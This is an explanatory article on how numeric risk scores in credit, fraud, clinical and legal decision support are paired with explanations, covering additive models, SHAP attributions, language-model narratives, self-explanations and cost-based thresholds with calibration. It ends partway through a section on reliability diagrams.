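# Numeric scores paired with faithful explanations in automated decision support

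## What a score, a threshold and a faithful explanation are

Many organisations use software to help people decide on loans, suspected fraud, medical cases or written work. For each case, the software gives a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default, and a reason for that number. A person reads both and then makes a decision, or checks one that the software has proposed. The number usually comes from a statistical model fitted to past cases. The reason often comes from a different program, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model produced the number.

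### The parts of a report

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) includes a loan refusal letter generated for research. The applicant comes from German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans from the 1970s that researchers still use for testing. The letter opens with a 70% likelihood of credit risk, a 25% threshold and a refusal. It then gives three factors. The applicant asked for 48 months to repay, while the average among approved applicants was around 18. The checking account held between 0 and 200 Deutschmarks. The credit history, however, counted in the applicant's favour. The letter closes with advice to ask for a shorter loan, and perhaps a smaller one.

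The 70% is the *score*, the number a system gives a case. A score can be a probability, as here, or a point on another scale, such as a fraud score of 560 out of 1,000. The *threshold* is the score at which the recommended action changes. This system recommends refusal at 25% or above. Van den Bulck and colleagues chose 25% because it gave them enough refusals for their statistics. A lender setting a threshold would have to weigh the cost of a bad loan against the cost of turning away a good customer. A system can also have two thresholds, with automatic approval below the lower one and automatic refusal above the upper one. The scores between them make up the *review band*, and those cases go to a person.

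The three reasons also came from numbers, called *attributions*. An attribution is a signed number that measures how far an input feature (a recorded fact about the case, such as income or loan length) moved the score up or down from a baseline. Two common methods of computing attributions are SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the scoring model's behaviour around one case and takes the attributions from the simple model.

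Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, give an example in which positive numbers count towards "bad risk" and negative numbers towards "good risk". A loan applicant wants 3,632 euros, which contributes +0.13. Her age of 22 contributes −0.12, renting her home −0.04, the purpose of the loan (a car) −0.03 and her sex −0.03. The five contributions add up to −0.09, and the model classifies her as "good risk".

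Few applicants could do much with such a list, so developers now have a language model turn it into a *narrative*, which is prose written from attributions computed on a separate scoring model. In the German Credit example, a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, produced the 70%. SHAP produced the attributions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter from the three largest attributions and the applicant's profile. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that uses the same arrangement to find money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The system computes 280 attributions for each customer above the alert threshold and passes the ten largest to a language model, along with the score, so that fraud analysts have a readable account when they sort alerts.

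Writing up the list of attributions as a narrative can add content that did not come from the scoring. In Cedro and Martens's example, the narrative describes the model as starting with the loan amount and then turning to the applicant's age as a counterweight. The attributions contain no such sequence, since a sum is the same in any order. The addition is probably harmless here.

A *self-explanation* is a language model's own account of why it gave a score or an answer. There is no separate scoring model, and there are usually no attributions. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) stress that a language model produces this account by the same process that produced the answer, without access to information about how that process went, so they doubt that self-explanations amount to introspection.

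### Four questions about the same report

Someone who receives a score and a reason can ask whether the score is accurate, whether the reason is faithful to the score, whether it is plausible, and whether it helps with the decision. People often confuse these questions, but a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

Accuracy is how well the score matches the world, and it includes both ranking and *calibration*. Ranking is how reliably the model scores bad loans above good ones. Given one bad loan and one good loan from the German test data, the random forest gives the bad one the higher score about 78% of the time. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 20% of cases scored 0.2 should turn out positive. A model can do well at ranking and badly at calibration. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026)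 describes a credit model, built from five smaller models, that ranks such pairs correctly about 95% of the time. Yet its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 12 percentage points on average, more than twice the limit the researchers had set. The German applicant's 70% is also no guide to how often such borrowers defaulted at the actual bank, because the sample heavily overrepresents bad loans, according to *South German Credit* (2019), the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected edition of the data.

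An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what drove the score, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. The usual source for the pair of terms is Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, who took the distinction from earlier authors and complained that most researchers either blurred it or never stated which property they were measuring. Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. If it is convincing and unfaithful, they write, this may be the worst case of all. (Some researchers use "faithful" for a different property. In work on hallucination, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes, it often means that an output stays true to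 what the user supplied.)

A narrative is faithful only if the attributions describe the scoring model correctly and the prose describes the attributions correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked the prose by comparing the stated value, direction and rank of each of the three features with the SHAP results. All of them matched in the German Credit letter. This comparison does not show whether SHAP described the random forest correctly.

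An explanation's usefulness for making decisions is also separate from its faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues call this usefulness actionability, and they point out that a perfectly faithful explanation can be too technical for anyone to use. An unfaithful explanation can also improve decisions, so better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they follow the model more often when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any of its answers.

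Pratama and Tseng report a case in which the written narrative contradicts the feature attributions. An applicant aged 34, with an income of $92,000, asks to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the model returns a default probability of 0.94. The size of the loan has the largest attribution, at +0.33, nearly three times the next largest. Income (−0.06), the venture purpose (−0.07) and age (−0.01) each lower the score slightly. Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, then generates a narrative that attributes the high risk to the applicant's "age, income, and home ownership status" and lists the venture purpose as a further danger. The narrative reverses the effects of age, income and venture purpose, and omits the loan amount.

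The score was probably sound. Of the 1,098 test applications that the model put above its threshold, 1,058 ended in default, though Pratama and Tseng do not report whether this one did. The stated reason was false of the model but easy to believe, since many people consider it risky to lend for a business venture. A loan officer who relied on it might verify the applicant's income and never ask why someone wants to borrow a full year's pay. Pratama and Tseng present this as one audited failure, not as a failure rate, and Van den Bulck and colleagues found that larger language models reverse directions much less often.

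A wrong score can also come with a faithful explanation. Suppose a fraud model gives a payment a high score because it came from a new country, and the explanation correctly gives this as the main reason. An analyst who knows that the customer moved abroad last month can see the mistake and overrule it. If the explanation had been more impressive but unfaithful, the analyst would not have seen the mistake. *Overreliance* means following a system's advice when the advice is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues worry mainly that self-explanations will lead to overreliance, because people often find them persuasive even when the answer is incorrect.

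### Why an expert's agreement does not show faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts in a field cannot test whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. They would not need the explanation if they already understood how the model reached its output, and without that understanding they have nothing to compare it with. They can judge only its plausibility, which is whether the reason resembles one they would have given themselves. A text generator trained on explanations written by people would do well on such a test regardless of what the scoring model had done.

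Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, measured both properties on the same model. They trained a classifier to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Two methods, MaRC and ISR, then extracted the passages that supposedly drove each prediction. They tested faithfulness by measuring the classifier's confidence, which should stay about as high when the classifier sees only the right passages (sufficiency) and drop when it sees the text without them (comprehensiveness). MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, against 0.25 and 0.45 for passages chosen at random. ISR scored 0.62 for comprehensiveness but only 0.28 for sufficiency, barely above the random passages.

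A legal expert then read the passages from ten cases, without the rest of the text, and judged whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that there had been one. MaRC's passages did neither in seven cases, and ISR's did neither in nine. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of a date. A second lawyer had picked out passages by hand, choosing whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches that kept the order of events. The expert found these far more useful, although they contained fewer words overall than MaRC's.

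So a passage can account for much of a classifier's confidence and still be worthless to a lawyer as a reason. The expert's rejection may well show that the classifier relies on things no lawyer would accept, which is important to know before anyone uses it, but it does not show that MaRC misdescribed the classifier. Approval would not have shown that MaRC described it correctly either, because a well-chosen paragraph that the classifier had ignored would have pleased the expert just as much.

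The study is small, with ten cases and one judge, and some of the disagreement is surely about broken sentences rather than law. The faithfulness scores also favor MaRC, because they measure whether passages are sufficient and comprehensive, which is what MaRC searches for. When Namazov and colleagues switched to a test that deletes the passages and retrains the classifier, ISR scored better than MaRC, though neither was the best method. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly in a form that people can read, so every test of faithfulness uses some stand-in for it, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the validation of such tests as an open problem.

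Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes and must leave something out, so anyone who looks hard enough will find a case where it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use. Some later evidence fits this view. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations help other models predict what a language model will do on similar inputs, and that the best ones correct about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. Purely invented explanations would be unlikely to help this much, though two thirds of the errors remain.

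### Reasons for a score and causes in the world

Even a faithful reason describes only how the model works. In the German Credit letter, the 48-month term raised the score, presumably because long loans in the data went bad more often. But a long term may not itself cause default, since borrowers who are already short of money may ask for more time. If so, making one of them repay within 18 months would raise the monthly payment and could make default more likely.

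The letter's advice to request a shorter loan is therefore advice about getting a lower score. Anyone with access to the model can check it with a *counterfactual input*, a copy of the case with one or more features changed (or a similar real case that differs in them), used to see how the score changes. Here, the counterfactual input is the same application with a term of 18 months instead of 48. If the score falls below 25%, the advice was good for getting the loan. Running the model again cannot show whether the applicant would then be more likely to repay, because that is a fact about the borrower rather than the model.

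An explanation can also omit a cause because another feature stands in for it. In Pratama and Tseng's data, each loan has an internal grade from A to G that partly reflects the applicant's past defaults. Their model relies heavily on the grade, the second most important of its 17 inputs, and hardly at all on the default record, which ranks sixteenth. A narrative that follows the attributions will therefore leave out past defaults. Pratama and Tseng conclude that a refusal notice written this way may be "accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision".

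Errors in the records cause a more basic problem. The UCI Machine Learning Repository warns that the widely used release of German Credit has severe errors in the key to its codes. For example, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that the code for foreign workers is reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a regional bank in southern Germany appear to be German. In the sample that Van den Bulck and colleagues drew, 98 of 100 applicants count as foreign workers. They excluded that feature from their scoring model but included credit history, and the letter's third reason is the odd claim that a "critical" credit history worked in the applicant's favour. If that label is also wrong, the letter correctly describes how the model used the recorded code but gives the applicant false information about their own credit history.

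## Four ways to produce a score and its explanation

How far an explanation can depart from its score depends on where the explanation comes from. Developers have four main options. They can choose a scoring model simple enough that its arithmetic is the explanation, compute attributions for a more complicated model afterwards, have a language model turn those attributions into a narrative, or ask one language model for both the score and the explanation.

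### A score that is a sum of readable terms

Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at −2. It adds 1.2 if debts exceed half of income and 0.8 if the applicant recently missed a payment, and it subtracts 0.5 for ten years in one job. An applicant who fits all three descriptions gets

−2 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.5.

The total is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. The model converts log-odds x into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which here gives about 0.38. Those four numbers make up the whole calculation, so a lender can show how the model reached the score by listing them.

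However, the terms are exact only in log-odds. For someone with no other entries, a missed payment raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.23, or 11 percentage points. For someone who already has high debts, the same 0.8 increase in log-odds raises it from 0.31 to 0.50, or 19 points. A lender who wants to use probabilities is therefore better off giving a counterfactual, such as "without the missed payment, this applicant would have scored 0.21 instead of 0.38."

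A scorecard is a model of this kind with small whole numbers for weights, so a person can add it up by hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a five-line example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Having at least two prior arrests adds a point, as does being between 18 and 24, and being 40 or over subtracts one. The points are log-odds again, with a starting value of −1. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, 0 means 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 4 means 95.3%. So a 45-year-old with no prior arrests gets 11.9%, and a 20-year-old with none gets 50%. People have drawn up such cards by hand since at least 1928, but here an algorithm chose the lines and the points from data. This is difficult because rounding the weights of an ordinary regression tends to give an inaccurate card, and searching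 for the best whole numbers takes a lot of computation.

Scorecards are the simplest members of a nested family: every scorecard is a linear model, and every linear model is a generalized additive model (*Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2021). A generalized additive model gives each feature a curve instead of a single weight, so risk can fall steeply with age and then level off. The score is still a sum of one number per feature. The explainable boosting machine, from Microsoft Research, builds the curves from many small decision trees and, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), gives exact explanations of individual predictions. Some versions add terms for selected pairs of features.

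*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an additive model built from about 10,000 home-equity credit applications released by FICO, a credit-scoring company. One of the 23 features is an external risk estimate, on which higher is safer. An applicant with an estimate of 33 falls below four cut-offs and gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 points. Subtracting a constant of 1.094 gives a total of 1.799. The researchers did not allow negative points for falling below a cut-off, so a better estimate can never raise the predicted risk. The model adds up the points within each of ten groups of features, such as delinquency and length of credit history. It then turns each group's total into a probability and combines the ten probabilities in a second weighted sum.

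Few people will read all of that, so the software also gives a short list of reasons, which can be a less faithful explanation of the score. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, it lists two reasons from each of the two groups that contributed most. The third and fourth reasons are that the average age of the applicant's accounts is at most 48 months and at most 69 months. Both are true of the model, but they give the same fact at two cut-offs, and the list leaves out the other eight groups.

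Additive models can also produce prose without a language model. *From Interpretability to Clinically Relevant Linguistic Explanations* (Berman, Gregoromichelaki and Parai, 2025) describes a prototype that uses fixed phrases to explain the predictions of a tool used by Swedish spine clinics to predict how patients will fare after surgery. If a patient has less back pain than average and this raises the predicted chance of success, the software prints "relatively mild back pain" among the positive factors. A reader will infer that the model associates milder pain with better results. This inference has to be right because the contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's pain and the average. When that difference is negative, the contribution can only be positive if the weight is also negative, which means that the model predicts better results for milder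 pain.

The designers still had to choose what to compare the patient with, and they used the average patient with the same diagnosis. If they had used the model's starting value, being male would never have appeared as a factor, because the data code men as 0 and zero times any weight is zero. Their chart of how each factor raises or lowers the probability is only approximate, because a factor's effect depends on the patient's other factors, just as a missed payment is worth 11 points to one borrower and 19 to another. They judged that an exact chart was not worth the trouble.

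An exact explanation can also be unreadable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, writes that the curves in explainable boosting machines are often so jagged and numerous that nobody could check them against expert knowledge. An exact explanation also describes only one model. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that different algorithms for fitting additive models led to different insights, so a lender who switches algorithms may give applicants different reasons based on the same records.

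### The argument over accuracy

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use readable models instead of trying to explain black boxes, which are models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or that their owners keep secret. If a separate explanation matched the black box everywhere, it could replace the black box, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for a tenth of cases, users do not know which tenth and cannot fully trust any of it. This argument applies better to LIME, which fits a stand-in model, than to SHAP, which divides up one score and does not try to reproduce the model.

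Rudin's practical arguments do not depend on the explanation method. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will be arrested again, does not take the seriousness of the current charge into account. Judges are supposed to consider the charge themselves, but Rudin suspects many do not know this. With a readable model, they would see that the charge was missing. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

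Rudin's best-known comparison is between COMPAS and three rules that an algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Their rates of true and false predictions are similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin calls it a myth that a more readable model must be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful features, and says she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and predictions improved when researchers understood the results well enough to correct the data.

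Other evidence from that period or earlier supports her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an old comparison in which simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. A review, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate.

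However, black boxes sometimes do predict better, and on average they have a clear lead in recent benchmarks. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on many datasets and gives each method an Elo rating, as in chess. The best version of the explainable boosting machine has 1292 points. XGBoost and LightGBM, which add up many decision trees that can each use several features, have 1446 and 1532. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a lead of 400 points on this scale means an expected win rate of 91%, so LightGBM, with its lead of 240 points, should beat the explainable boosting machine on about four datasets in five. The margins are smaller than this win rate may suggest, since the best method's error on an average dataset was 14.4% below the explainable boosting machine's and 8.3% below LightGBM's.

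Tabular foundation models are now the leaders. These are large neural networks that developers pretrain on many tables and then apply to new ones. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on 51 datasets, and the top entry wins about 95% of its comparisons. *TabTune* (2025) reports that these models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees and are also better calibrated.

How well additive models compare with black boxes depends largely on whether features matter in combination. Koike compared models on six datasets, and on the classification tasks the two kinds performed about equally well. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, the root-mean-square error was 99.8 for an explainable boosting machine with one curve per feature, 49.4 with terms for pairs of features, and 40.6 for the best black box. Presumably the hour of the day matters differently on working days and at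 weekends, and a sum of separate curves cannot represent that. Koike's own model, a sum of 15 smooth hills and valleys that a person could plausibly inspect, had an error of 66.0. Making the model readable in practice, and not just in principle, meant giving up a good part of the accuracy gained from the pairs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models are most competitive on small datasets.

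For credit, the most directly relevant data support Rudin, who also worked on the FICO model. That model ranks pairs of good and bad borrowers correctly 80.6% of the time and XGBoost 80.0%, which is not a significant difference. Both used features that Chen and colleagues had already divided into intervals. On the raw features, XGBoost scored only 78.2%, so careful data preparation mattered more than the choice of model.

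A benchmark average cannot show whether a readable model would match a black box for a particular lender or hospital. Rudin proposes a direct test, which is to require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well a readable model does on the same task. She concedes that readable models take more work and expertise to build, and that companies that charge for each prediction have little reason to publish a model made of three rules. But she argues that an analyst's time costs little compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a court or a hospital.

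In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last layer of a tabular foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The modified model performed as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A loan officer using it could see which earlier borrowers counted most towards a score, but not why the network treats them as similar to the current applicant.

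### A black box with attributions computed afterwards

A bank that chooses a black-box model gets a score without readable terms, so it runs a second program to compute attributions. The program queries the scoring model many times, replacing some of the applicant's features with other values, and uses the changes in the score to calculate how much of it to attribute to each feature. This doesn't alter the original score, and the bank can use whichever model predicts best.

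SHAP's attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, as the terms of an additive model do. But when features interact, a feature's attribution may not match how much the score would change without that feature. Suppose a fraud model gives 0.9 to payments that come from both a new device and a new country, and 0.1 to all others. With 0.1 as the baseline, SHAP gives each feature +0.4, and these correctly add up to the 0.8 difference. If the device turned out to be an old one, the score would drop to 0.1, not to the 0.5 that an analyst might reasonably infer from the attributions. An additive model with a term for the pair would show 0.8 for the combination and nothing for either feature alone.

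Koike illustrates the same problem with a model of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Passengers with the same value of a feature receive quite different SHAP attributions for it because its effect depends on their other features. The plots do not show which features those are.

An approximation can also match most of the original model's scores while using features that the model does not. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be non-linear and may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

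Reasons that are each defensible can still confuse the person who receives them. Chen and colleagues give the example of a consumer whose credit agency praises them for using little of their available credit but also warns that they have too few accounts. The consumer can't tell whether to borrow more or less. They could work this out from the full calculation, but the agency keeps it secret.

Computing attributions also takes time. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes SHAP as too slow for interactive use with the newest models. It introduces a network that produces the prediction and the attributions together, more than 1,000 times faster. The network's attributions closely but not exactly match those from a standard SHAP method.

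### Attributions that a language model turns into prose

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, describe in detail what a language model receives when it has to write a narrative. Their prompt contains:

- the goal, which is to write a narrative that explains a prediction, and a short account of how SHAP works;
- a description of the dataset and of what the scoring model predicts;
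- a table with a row for each feature, giving its name, its SHAP value, its value in this case, its average value and its meaning, with the largest attributions first;
- the predicted probability;
- rules on format and content, such as a limit of ten sentences and four features.

The prompt does not include the scoring model, so the language model cannot check whether the SHAP table is correct. He and Martens assume it is and try to make the prose match it.

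They do this in a loop. A language model, the Narrator, writes a draft. A second language model call extracts each feature's importance rank, whether it pushed the prediction up or down, and its value from the draft. Ordinary code compares these with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch, such as a wrong value for savings. The Narrator then revises the draft, and the loop repeats until the code finds no mismatch or it reaches the round limit. In some versions, another component, the Critic, also supplies the correct answer. In others, a Coherence Agent suggests ways to make the text flow better.

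One early draft explained a prediction about whether a student would pass. It gave 5 instead of 4 for how often the student went out, reversed the effect of weekend drinking, and swapped the ranks of going out and past failures. The comparison caught all three errors.

He and Martens tested the loop on 100 cases from five datasets, with random forests as the scoring models. To leave room for improvement, they had a DeepSeek model write four sets of narratives and started from the worst set. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simplest version, the number of narratives with at least one mismatch fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. When five language models voted on what each draft contained, one faulty narrative was left. Its value for savings was marked as wrong in the feedback, but the correct value wasn't given. Claude and GPT-5 could usually look up the correct entry themselves.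 Adding the Critic cut DeepSeek-V3.2's faulty narratives from 14 to 5.

The Coherence Agent made the results worse. With it, 28 of Claude's 100 narratives still had mismatches at the end, or 25 in a variant, and ranking accuracy fell below its starting level. In one credit case, it proposed moving a sentence about the applicant's other instalment plans, an unfavourable factor, so that all the favourable factors would be together. The text would have read better, but the order would no longer have shown which factors mattered most.

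Common sense can also cause errors. In one student's case, the model had treated a lack of family support as a reason to expect a pass, but the narrative described it as a disadvantage, as most people would. This mistake is worrying because a surprising attribution may be the reader's best clue that the scoring model has learned something wrong, and the narrative hid it.

The loop also has limits that the headline result does not show. Extraction sometimes fails when the wording is vague, since it is hard to rank a "slight" effect against a "minor" one. In four cases, all five voting models misread the text. More rounds did not help much. Longer explanations were harder, and GPT-5's final accuracy on ranks fell from about 97% with four features to 83% with eight. He and Martens examined the narratives that failed the check but not the ones that passed. For those, they relied on earlier work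 in which a different model had let no faulty narrative through.

The check covers only rank, direction and value. One narrative about a football match adds that a team's 22 fouls probably reflected poor discipline. The SHAP table contains nothing about discipline, and the loop does not test the claim.

### One language model for both score and rationale

A language model can also produce both the score and its explanation. A school might give it an essay and a marking scheme and ask for a mark out of ten with a reason. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the instructions, the essay and what the model has already written.

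If the mark comes first, the probability of the reply is

P(mark, reason | essay) = P(mark | essay) × P(reason | essay, mark).

The model writes the mark before the reason, so the reason cannot have produced the mark. The reason can still be accurate, since the same network has processed the same essay, and self-explanations do help predict what a model will do on similar inputs. But the model is now continuing text that includes the mark, and a fluent continuation justifies that mark. If someone changed a 6 to a 3 before the model wrote the reason, the model would probably justify the 3.

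Asking for the reason first gives

P(reason, mark | essay) = P(reason | essay) × P(mark | essay, reason).

Now the reason can influence the mark. However, the second factor still includes the essay, and nothing in the way the model generates text forces it to rely on the reason instead. The reason might praise the structure and criticise the use of evidence while the mark depends mostly on length. At the extreme, the model would give the same mark whatever reason it had written. One can test this by editing the reason and letting the model continue from there, or by editing the essay to see whether the features the reason mentions affect the mark.

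Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before their visible reply. That reasoning can affect the score, but the short rationale shown to the user is usually written separately afterward and may leave out factors that affected the score. The score itself, such as a probability of 0.38, may not be calibrated either, and checking this requires comparing the model's probabilities with past outcomes.

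This design is the easiest to set up because it needs no training data or attribution software, and it works on free text. But it also offers the fewest assurances. He and Martens mention the criticism that faithfulness is harder to control when language models explain predictions directly.

### A language model that finds evidence for an additive model

Patient notes are hard to use because there are so many of them, and their prose is hard to fit into an additive model. In *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, McInerney, Dickinson and colleagues (2024) used a language model to read the notes and an additive model to compute the scores. They used intensive care records to predict diagnoses of cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs).

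The language model, FLAN-T5, first answers a yes-or-no question about each note, such as whether the patient is at risk of pneumonia. If the answer is yes, it writes a short snippet of evidence. A smaller model, Clinical BERT, converts each snippet into a vote for or against each diagnosis, without seeing the other snippets. The system averages the votes and adds a starting value that reflects how common the diagnosis is. It then converts the total from log-odds to a probability.

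The votes therefore determine the score exactly, but they are easy to misread. Suppose the starting value for pneumonia is −2 and three snippets have votes of +3, +1 and −1. The average vote is +1, so the total is −1 and the probability is 27%. The software also shows the risk calculated from each snippet alone, which is 73% for the first. McInerney and colleagues found these single-snippet figures somewhat inflated, and asked the clinicians who tested the system to judge mainly by the direction of the figures.

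Four clinicians reviewed patients' records under time pressure and then rated the system's top-ranked snippets. They found 37.8% of the snippets useful or very useful, compared with 24.2% when the language model's confidence determined the order and 25.6% when the system used raw sentences from the notes. The evidence changed a clinician's estimate in seven cases. Two of those changes raised the estimate for a condition that later notes confirmed, and five concerned other conditions. Each version of the system was tested on only about 20 patients.

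Black-box models given the same snippets predicted no better, which further supports Rudin's argument. However, access to the complete notes usually improved predictions, so the loss of accuracy came from reducing the notes to snippets, not from adding up the votes.

The weakness of this approach is that the evidence can be false. A clinician checked 42 snippets that FLAN-T5 had not copied word for word and found that five were partly or wholly invented. One described a bleeding colon lesion that, according to the note, the patient no longer had. Clinicians had earlier rated three of the five as useful. The additive model's explanation faithfully showed how it used these snippets, but not whether they were true.

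### Guarantees, tests and costs

The designs differ in what their users can take for granted and what someone has to check.

| Design | Guarantee | What needs testing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model or scorecard | The terms add up to the score in log-odds | Accuracy against a black box on the same data; whether a shortened list of reasons misleads | More work to build; less accuracy on some data, especially where features interact |
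| Black box with SHAP attributions | Exact attributions add up to the score minus the baseline | Whether the score responds to changes in a feature as its attribution suggests | Extra computation for each case |
| Attributions plus a narrative | None for the prose | The attributions; the rank, direction and value of each feature in the text; any reasons the text adds | Several language-model calls for each case if a loop checks the text |
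| One language model for score and rationale | None that the rationale explains the score | Calibration; whether the score changes when someone edits the rationale or the case | Little to set up, but the most to test |
| Language model retrieves, additive model scores | The votes and the starting value determine the score | Whether each snippet is true to the notes; whether readers understand the votes | Some accuracy; experts' time to check the evidence |

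## Setting a threshold on the score

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a decision. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and on whether the score is calibrated.

### The cost rule

Suppose a bank can block a payment or let it through, and its model gives the probability p that the payment is fraudulent. Blocking a legitimate payment is a false alarm, or false positive, and costs C_FP. Letting a fraud through is a miss, or false negative, and costs C_FN. If the bank blocks the payment, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it lets the payment through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

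p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The bank should then block a payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent, even though the payment is nine times as likely to be legitimate. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if a score is calibrated and the decision-maker has no other information, no other way of using the score has a lower expected cost.

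Each cost in the formula is the difference between the outcome of a wrong decision and that of the right one, and people often get these costs muddled. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, criticises the cost table published with the German Credit dataset, which charges 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one and nothing for correct decisions. The two entries for refusal should be equal, because refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever applied. Suppose the bank lends to one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each. It gains 1 and loses 5, so it ends up 4 down. If it had lent to four good customers instead, it would be 4 up. The difference is 8, but the published table gives 6. The mistake doesn't change the threshold, which is 1/6 either way, or the saving from one policy over another for a fixed set of applicants. It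 distorts only the totals and comparisons between different sets of customers, such as the one above.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraud is worth $20 to the bank and refusing a legitimate payment costs it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraud loses all of it. The threshold for refusal is therefore about 0.40 for a $10 payment, 0.15 for $100 and 0.04 for $1,000. If both payments score 0.10, the bank should approve the $100 payment and refuse the $1,000 one.

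### When the displayed probability is wrong

Suppose the bank with the 0.09 threshold uses software that gives some payments a score of 0.15, but only 7% of those payments are fraudulent. The bank blocks them all. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 10, blocking costs 0.93 per payment on average, while letting them through would have cost 0.70, so the bank loses an average of 0.23 per payment by blocking them.

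Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues prove a general formula for this loss in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025). When miscalibration puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold, the loss is the sum of the two costs times the distance between the true frequency and the threshold. Here that is 11 × (0.091 − 0.07), or 0.23. When the case stays on the correct side, the loss is zero. For example, a score of 0.60 with a true frequency of 0.30 is a much larger error than the one above, but it causes no loss because the bank should block the payment at either value.

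A model's average calibration error is therefore a poor guide to how much the error worsens decisions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this on six pretrained hate-speech detection models, using 14 datasets and 11 thresholds. Their formula predicted most of the variation in how much recalibration helped (r² = 0.88), while the standard measures of calibration error predicted very little. For the same reason, a model can improve overall while its decisions at a particular threshold barely improve. Still, someone who reads a miscalibrated score of 0.60 as a 60% chance is misinformed, and may use the number for something other than that decision.

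Scores often go wrong because the cases a model learned from had a different share of positives than the cases it scores. Elkan's correction amounts to multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. About 30% of the loans in German Credit are bad. If the true share at a bank were 5%, and nothing else differed, the 70% score in the refusal letter described earlier would become 22%, which is below the letter's 25% threshold, so the applicant would get the loan.

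### Measuring and repairing calibration

The usual check for calibration is a reliability diagram. An analyst sorts past cases into bins by score and plots the average score in each bin against the share that turned out positive. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high.

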